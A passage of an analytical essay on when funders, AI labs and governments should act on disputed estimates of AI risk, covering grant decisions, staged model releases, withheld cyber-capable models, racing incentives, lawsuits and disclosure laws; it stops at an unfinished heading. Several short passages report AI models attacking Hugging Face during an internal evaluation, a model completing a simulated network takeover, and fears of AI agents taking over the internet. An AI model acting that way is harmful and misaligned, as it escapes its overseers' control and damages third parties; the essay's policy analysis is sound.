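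Another commenter replied that the important question was whether OpenAI would have made enough progress to attract Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019. Suppose each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with no other money would have a 26% chance of a breakthrough from thirty extra experiments. But OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, and if it could have drawn on all of that, it would almost certainly have succeeded without the extra thirty.

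So the grant probably didn't speed up OpenAI much, but its benefits are just as hard to establish. Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, though the first commenter concedes that it is difficult to show what any board member changed. Open Philanthropy was right to plan in advance to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did, but outsiders still can't answer that question with confidence.

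### Paying people to change a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its estimates about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, strongly suspected that it was making at least one of three mistakes: caring about AI at all, caring too little, or focusing on the wrong aspects. He published his probabilities and specified which changes to them would win $500,000.

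| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Prize for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| People develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| People develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

Moving the estimate for either of the first two claims below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Winning this top prize on the first claim required less evidence if you argued that the danger was small, because lowering the estimate from 15% to 3% means dividing the odds by about 6, while raising it to 75% means multiplying them by 17.

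The design had two strengths. Critics knew what the fund believed and how far they had to shift its estimates, and the fund said the answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. But the fund would judge the entries itself, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions on AI would admit a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to award smaller prizes to entries the fund had wrongly passed over. FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest reached that stage. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

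Open Philanthropy then ran what it called a "spiritual successor", with $225,000 for six winners. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that 135 people or teams entered. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won one of the two first prizes for their argument about interest rates. At least three of the other winners also argued against common reasons for fear, including one who thought AI was less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, calling the tournament the best recent challenge to its own views. However, the judges didn't endorse every winning argument, and the announcement gave no new probabilities, so readers couldn't tell whether the contest had changed any grants.

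### Whether funders create experts who agree with them

Critics say these funders pay people to study AI risk, then treat those people's concern as independent evidence that the risk is serious. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a field has 20 specialists, half of them worried, and a funder pays for 80 new posts. If worried people are more likely to apply and fill 64 of the posts, the worried share of the field rises from 50% to 74%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the funder then became more worried because a larger share of specialists was worried, it would be counting its own opinion twice.

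Berger and Oehlsen reply that they deliberately support experts who disagree with them and with each other. They have funded one group that found AI could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another that found the AI models of the time didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. They also mention the prize for the Forecasting Research Institute. Some prominent researchers who now warn about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, were famous long before the field had much money.

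This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy funds only people who agree with it, but it does less to address self-selection, because people who think AI safety is a waste of time will seldom apply for grants to work on it. The Forecasting Research Institute also isn't entirely independent of Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it before awarding the prize.

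A funder could learn more by paying able people to study the subject when they would never have chosen it themselves, and by promising them the money regardless of what they conclude. The institute's study of sceptics and concerned specialists, funded by Open Philanthropy, came close to this, and the sceptics barely changed their estimates.

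## When should an AI lab act on its own estimate?

Funders usually know little about a new AI model beyond what its developer tells them, while the developer may have tested it for months. A lab should therefore trust its own tests of what a model can do over the consensus of people who haven't seen the results. It has much less reason to trust its own judgment of how likely a catastrophe is, or of whether the world is safer because the lab is in business, because it has little private evidence on those questions and a lot of money at stake.

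### What a lab knows and what it wants to believe

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. To help with this, it published three kinds of figures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. An outside forecaster without such figures isn't the lab's peer in judging how soon a better model will arrive, just as a friend who hasn't seen the restaurant bill isn't your peer in judging what each person owes.

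A lab's advantage over outsiders depends on having run the relevant tests. OpenAI's researchers knew their unreleased model far better than any outsider did, but they still didn't expect it to solve a Millennium problem.

A catastrophe also depends on people the lab can't test. A lab may know that its model can find a way into a hospital's computers, but a security agency knows more about who would want to break in, and the hospital knows more about its backups. The lab gets useful evidence from attempts to misuse its own products, but it doesn't see what attackers do elsewhere.

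A lab's commercial interests can bias its estimate of danger in either direction, but it suits every lab to believe that the world is better off with that lab among the leaders. Its staff will tend to agree, because people who disagree seldom apply and employees who come to disagree often leave. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### OpenAI's bet on scaling

Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI bet that language models would keep improving if it made them much bigger and trained them on more text. Its first GPT model, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 to pay for the computing power, and raised $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

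Many researchers thought the field needed new ideas rather than more scaling. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, and their paper won an award at the field's main conference. In the best survey evidence, from 2022, only 17% of language researchers agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods would practically solve any important problem in their field. That was a strong claim, so some of the other 83% may still have expected a great deal from scaling. The respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the claim, so they greatly overestimated its popularity.

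OpenAI could test its bet in small steps. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published measurements of loss, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut loss by about 11%, and some of the trends held across a ten-million-fold range. GPT-3's loss was later close to what the trend predicted.

OpenAI's rivals had much of the same evidence, but OpenAI gave it more weight and spent accordingly. Google researchers had invented and published the design that GPT models use, and a team at Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017. If the curve had flattened, OpenAI and its backers would mostly have lost their own money, so even a modest chance of success could have justified the next step.

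OpenAI was right about the trend but wrong about some details. In 2022 DeepMind showed that the 2020 recipe produced models too big for the amount of text they learned from. Its 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times the size trained with the same computing power. The curve also predicted only loss, so nobody could use it to predict that GPT-3 would add two three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, let alone what people might do with such a model. OpenAI's success at forecasting loss therefore gave it little authority on how much harm a better text generator would do, which was the question it faced with GPT-2.

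### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not publish the full GPT-2, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a version with less than a tenth of the parameters and called the decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Critics accused OpenAI of spreading fear to win publicity, and complained that other scientists couldn't check its results. The delay also protected the public for less time than OpenAI had planned, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

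By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people how credible they found the models' writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Such a small difference was a sensible reason to publish the full model.

OpenAI was right that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models. Its fear of widespread harm looks exaggerated, though the absence of harm is weak evidence when the most capable version had been public for only a few months. The nine-month delay was still defensible because it only mildly inconvenienced researchers, while OpenAI could never have taken the model back after releasing it. Its mistake was not to state a probability of harm or say what result would have led it to keep the model private, so outsiders could not score its forecast. OpenAI also gave sceptics an example to use against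 the next lab that called a model dangerous.

### The withholding of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described as "strikingly capable" at computer security. Instead of selling it to the public, Anthropic gave it to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

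Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its staff were more worried that Mythos could also turn flaws into working tools and combine the tools into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

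InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether the announcement was hype or marketing, in which sceptics brought up GPT-2, from 2019. Others doubted that benchmark scores showed the model was worth its cost. The software developer Simon Willison disagreed with the sceptics in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

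The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which gave readers a source besides Anthropic and Reddit. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute had given AI models the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with earlier ones. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute concluded that Mythos was a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

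Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A month later, a newer version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

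Outside estimates of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing had been too low. In November 2025 the institute thought they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond the faster trend. This supports Anthropic's claim about capability, but it also shows that a rival was close behind, so withholding Mythos could give defenders only a short head start.

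On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to offer such models widely once it could do so safely, though a sceptic can read the quick release as a sign that the danger was never so great. Three days after the release, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart.

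Mythos was a stronger case for acting on private evidence than GPT-2 was, because a software company can check whether a reported flaw is real, and an outside institute confirmed the main claim within weeks. Nobody can observe the attacks that an immediate release would have caused, so we don't know how much withholding Mythos helped. Withholding it also left companies outside the partnership, but not Anthropic, waiting for their turn to search their own software.

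Withholding a model from customers may not be enough either. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal safety evaluation. A lab that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell also has to ask whether it is too dangerous to test in the usual way.

### Building what you think may be disastrous

Dario Amodei gives a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", yet Anthropic keeps building more powerful models. These can be consistent, because 25% is his estimate of the danger from everyone's AI combined. Anthropic's decision depends on how that risk would change if the company stopped, which the 25% doesn't measure. Continuing makes the world safer if the risk would rise to 27% without Anthropic, but more dangerous if it would fall to 23%.

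In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic lowers the risk from AI. He says the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, so he rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds. A careful company can invent safety methods that others copy. It can also make caution an advantage in hiring. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped, others would continue, possibly including authoritarian states.

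He admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. As a rough calculation, suppose each year of safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and ten years of it would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 25%. If the careful lab's presence makes powerful AI arrive a year sooner, nine years of research leave the chance at about 29%. The lab would then have to cut the risk by 13% just to make up for the lost year. If powerful AI arrived three years sooner, the lab would have to cut the risk by about a third.

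Anthropic can count the companies that copied its practices, but it has no test that measures how much danger those practices removed or when powerful AI would have arrived without the company. Its private evidence is weakest and its financial interest strongest on this estimate, so it should give its own opinion little extra weight.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it warned of disaster, and that the rules Amodei favours would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. A rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one, but a company that sincerely wants to reduce risk should be willing to support some rules that would hurt it more than its rivals.

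### Why the most worried may race hardest

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a simple game to show why fear of disaster may not slow anyone down. Two developers compete for a prize, V, that goes only to the first to deploy. Deploying costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both developers suffer the loss D, whoever built it. Their expected payoffs are:

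first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = −(1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better by πV − I, however large that loss would be.

If each developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the loss no longer cancels. The advantage of going first becomes:

π(own)V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

The paper calls the last term the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster and the distrust of the rival. The table uses a prize of 100, a cost of 10 and an 80% chance that a developer's own AI is safe.

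| Chance the rival's AI is safe | Loss in a disaster | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 600 | −50 | −120 | 70 |
| 80% | 1,200 | −170 | −240 | 70 |
| 70% | 600 | −50 | −180 | 130 |
| 70% | 1,200 | −170 | −360 | 190 |

In every row, a developer expects deployment to hurt it more than help it, but deploys anyway. If each developer believes the third row is true of the other, both hurry, even though at least one of them is mistaken.

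The result assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. If nobody deployed, both would get zero, which is better than every payoff in the table. In the third row, a developer should hold back if doing so has more than a 72% chance of stopping the rival too. So if a lab says it must build because others will, it should publish its estimate of what they would do if it stopped. Its rivals are well placed to dispute that estimate.

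The game also leaves out much of what real labs can do. It has only two players, the loser gets nothing, and neither can share safety methods with the other. Amodei says that his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones.

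That is a reasonable argument about when a delay is useful, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was behind in 2023 and ahead in 2026. It would be more persuasive if Anthropic slowed down while its competitors were catching up.

### The lawsuit and the proposal for limits

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on a California law against unfair competition and cites real cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

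The warnings are fair evidence that the five companies knew of the danger, but much weaker evidence of what a ban on those companies would achieve, because Amodei's one-in-four estimate covers AI from every source and developers abroad would be free to continue. If the suit leads courts to treat a leader's estimate as an admission, lawyers will advise leaders to stop giving estimates, and outsiders will know even less about what labs believe. But if a company can announce a 25% chance of disaster without changing anything, it has little reason to estimate that chance carefully.

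Two weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked the industry to tie such beliefs to action. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

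Agreed limits would address the problem in the racing game, because a lab could wait without handing the prize to a rival. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that careful labs need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. In the game, though, voluntary agreements probably fail, because the prize for breaking them is as large as before. The paper suggests changing the payoffs instead, by making developers share the prize or forfeit a large deposit if they deploy an AI without independent certification. It also predicts that small disasters won't slow the race. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which is weak evidence against that prediction.

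OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November, although he acknowledged that they show competitors where it stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

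Anthropic replied on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, who led the work on loss curves at OpenAI in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and labs could also game the measure.

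Kaplan's objection is sound, though it also suits his company, which might not want OpenAI to choose the measure. Still, OpenAI published sensitive data first and another lab matched it within two weeks, which is the kind of imitation Amodei's strategy relies on.

### Guarding against convenient estimates

A lab that sets a threshold before a test will find it harder to decide afterwards that an alarming result is acceptable. OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules, and in August 2026 it announced early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach it (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's extra monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.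 OpenAI slowed down while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, which makes its concern more credible.

Liu also quotes the suspicion that a lab could blame safety when a training run is going badly. Outsiders can rule this out only if the threshold refers to results they can check. OpenAI's rules for September were vaguer. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards, and a week later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A lab can also change its threshold. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is when the pressure to relax them is strongest. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe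 AI was possible. His promise would mean more if he listed the test results that would change his mind.

Published reasoning lets critics find errors, but the lab still chooses what to publish. Outside testers can look for what it left out. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have legal authority. Evaluators whom Anthropic can dismiss, and who earn a fraction of what its employees do, may hope to be hired by the company they are judging. The British institute was a better check on Mythos because a government pays it, but it still depended on Anthropic for early access. An evaluator would be more independent if the lab couldn't end its access or veto its report, and if someone other than the lab chose and paid it.

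Even honest staff can mislead themselves by questioning only the results they dislike. A safety test might fail 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A lab that runs it once would clear 20% of dangerous models. If the lab accepts every pass but repeats the test once after a fail, it would clear 36% of them. Each repeat seems reasonable, since some fails are mistakes. If the lab runs the test three times for every model and goes by the majority, it would clear only about 10% of dangerous models and still clear 97% of harmless ones, as long as the tests' errors are independent.

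The same discipline applies to frightening results. A lab that repeats a hacking test until its model does something spectacular, then reports only that attempt, will exaggerate the danger. A lab deciding whether to build such models at all has no test to repeat, but it can at least write down its argument, replace its own name with a rival's, and ask whether it would still be convinced.

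## When should a government act on an estimate that experts dispute?

When a government restricts AI because it fears a catastrophe, people who don't share that fear must also obey. A government therefore needs stronger reasons than a lab does to impose a burdensome restriction based on a disputed estimate. Governments may face this choice soon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

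### What is different about a state

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens who use state power over one another owe each other reasons they could all reasonably accept. They can appeal to scientific conclusions only "when these are not controversial". Taken strictly, this would stop a government from relying on a lab's 20% estimate, and also on the experts' 1% estimate if enough informed people reject it. Rawls meant the rule for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and few safety laws would pass if legislators had to wait for every scientist to agree. Still, someone who loses her business because of a disputed forecast has a complaint that she wouldn't have if she had lost it because an inspector measured a gas leak.

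People exposed to a danger can also object to a government's decision. If a government lets a lab release a model because officials put the risk at 1%, they are also deciding for people who put the risk at 20% and can't opt out of the consequences.

A national rule also makes mistakes harder to notice. American states regulate AI in different ways, so researchers can compare the results. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would override the states' AI laws and end that comparison.

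Governments may also hold secret evidence, such as intelligence about what a hostile state is building. That can be a good reason to depart from outside opinion, just as a lab can reasonably trust its own tests. But the people harmed by the decision can't check the evidence, and Team B exaggerated Soviet strength even though it had access to secret evidence. A government can at least show the evidence to outside experts with security clearances, and tell an affected company enough for it to reply.

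### The case against using extinction estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the duty to give reasons. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would change a law before seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should treat estimates of extinction from AI the same way, and they consider three ways a forecaster might justify one to a sceptic.

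She could point to past cases, as a car insurer does. The insurer has records of many similar drivers, and its estimate might change by only 20% or so if it chose a different group of them. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk, but they involve today's AI, not the systems people fear.

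When experts dispute an estimate, a government official could rely on a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size. No such theory exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but even if they got the date right, they still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

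That leaves her own judgment, which a government might trust if she had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

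Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough, which is still a lot. Hardly any of those questions could be about extinction, so better tests could identify forecasters who habitually exaggerate small risks, but they wouldn't show who is right about AI.

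Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that self-selection among AI researchers and forecasters makes published estimates too high. They acknowledge that other biases could make estimates too low, but set those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to companies using extinction forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of nearer milestones.

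### Inaction rests on an estimate too

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a claim about an unprecedented event. The reader also thought policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Suppose a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. A government that refuses to delay is then acting as though the chance is no higher than 5%, even if no official has written down a number.

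The best argument against acting on a disputed estimate is that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, but governments don't always place it there. Makers of medicines and airliners have to show that their products are safe enough before selling them, while makers of word processors don't. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about which of these products AI resembles, so they can't settle who bears the burden of proof without arguing about how dangerous AI is.

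*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities in policy. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers let the public see who is consistently accurate and can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. But officials may not interpret probabilities as forecasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. An official who compared 15% with a threshold for action might have reached a very different conclusion.

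Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about how people will respond. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because governments would try to deflect it, but they would still need to do so. Similarly, an expert may put AI risk at 1% because she expects strict regulation, so a legislator who cites her estimate as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it.

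The essay's argument is also much weaker for dangers that people can test. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated company network. A government can base a restriction on that kind of result without estimating the risk of extinction, which nobody can test.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

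The AI Security Institute estimates that AI models' hacking abilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow about 34-fold in the two years it might take to pass a law. Officials would have based the law on tests of models that hardly anyone still used by the time it passed.

Governments can get the evidence sooner, though, because AI companies hold much of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up ways for leading developers to report what they find. If a reporting rule turns out to be unnecessary, it will mostly have created extra paperwork.

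Governments can also prepare for harm without knowing how likely it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by repairing software quickly or keeping hospitals running without their computers. Kapoor and his colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that governments can rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them.

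This advice also depends on an estimate that the first serious failures will be survivable and will leave time to adapt. Someone who thinks AI could take control suddenly and permanently would expect much less from backup systems, but could still support them as protection against smaller disasters.

### Policies that depend less on the number

The action threshold from earlier is the cost of a policy divided by the harm it would prevent. We can use it to see how much the case for each kind of policy depends on the disputed probability. The table uses invented but plausible figures for a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

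| Policy | Net cost | Share of the harm prevented | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | $20 million | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Resilience | $1 billion | 20% | 0.5% |
| Restriction triggered by a defined capability | $20 billion, if triggered | 50% | 4%, once the capability exists |
| Ban or long pause | $150 billion | 90% | 17% |

The resilience programme costs $5 billion but saves $4 billion by reducing ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts, so its net cost is $1 billion. With these figures, a government should adopt the first two policies whether it believes the experts' estimate of 1% or a lab's estimate of 20%. To decide on a ban, it has to choose between the two estimates.

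American states have mostly begun with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legislator who thinks extinction from AI is impossible could vote for all three laws, because they would also help expose ordinary failures.

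These laws could gradually build a record of cases. Incident reports can show how often safeguards fail and whether the failures are getting worse, though they can't show the chance of extinction. Reporting by itself prevents little harm. If a danger develops faster than the record does, a state with only reporting rules will know more about the danger but won't be much safer.

A restriction that takes effect only when AI reaches a defined capability can win support from people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. Suppose two advisers agree that a catastrophe is 10% likely if AI becomes able to attack a power grid without help, and impossible otherwise. The first thinks AI has an 80% chance of reaching that ability and the second thinks 5%, so their overall estimates are 8% and 0.5%. Although the second expects the restriction in the table never to take effect, both should support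 it, because they both put the danger above 4% once the capability exists.

Such triggers work only if someone tests for the right ability in time. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late. The choice between a capability trigger and a harm trigger also matters. In October 2026 Anthropic drafted a proposal that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This threshold defines how bad the harm must be, but officials would still have to judge how likely a model was to cause it, which experts dispute.

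### The Lighthill report

Britain once cut AI research largely because of one outsider's low estimate. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of much of the work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but he thought that research on general-purpose robots, meant to connect the two, had largely failed.

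Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten options at each step, a plan of five steps has 100,000 versions, and a plan of 20 steps has a hundred billion billion. A program that searched through the possibilities could therefore work in a toy world but be useless in the real one. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that researchers had known about this problem from the start. Other scientists were far more hopeful, and some had told Lighthill that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

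The council reduced its support, and AI research in Britain survived mainly at a few universities, including Edinburgh. Lighthill's forecast for the next two decades was more accurate than the enthusiasts'. But ten years later the government launched the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million and including AI, because it feared falling behind Japan. By then, Geoffrey Hinton, who had earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain.

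Lighthill's scepticism about the near future didn't justify such deep cuts. Funding a few more groups would have cost little, and even a small chance of success within 50 years might have been worth the expense. The council published replies from other scientists alongside the report, but the historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill an early steer, so his advice was less independent than it appeared.

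### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that the move came "with remarkably little media attention".

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said three weeks earlier that it was no longer enough for the country to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies such as advanced chips, and that it needed as large a lead as possible. The stated reasons for the controls were China's military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance, which an official could accept without any opinion on AGI. But controls this broad made much more sense if AI was going to be central to national power, which far fewer people believed in October 2022 than a year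 later.

The evidence on the export controls' effects is mixed. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could legally sell in China, and the US government took a year to ban those too. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these weaker chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that the controls slowed his company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 because they had encouraged Chinese competitors, though he had an obvious interest in ending them.

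Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Without the controls, the gap might have been two months or six. Nobody can tell, and the US government never said how large a gap it expected or what result would count as failure, so supporters and critics can both cite the seven months as evidence.

### The suspension of Fable 5

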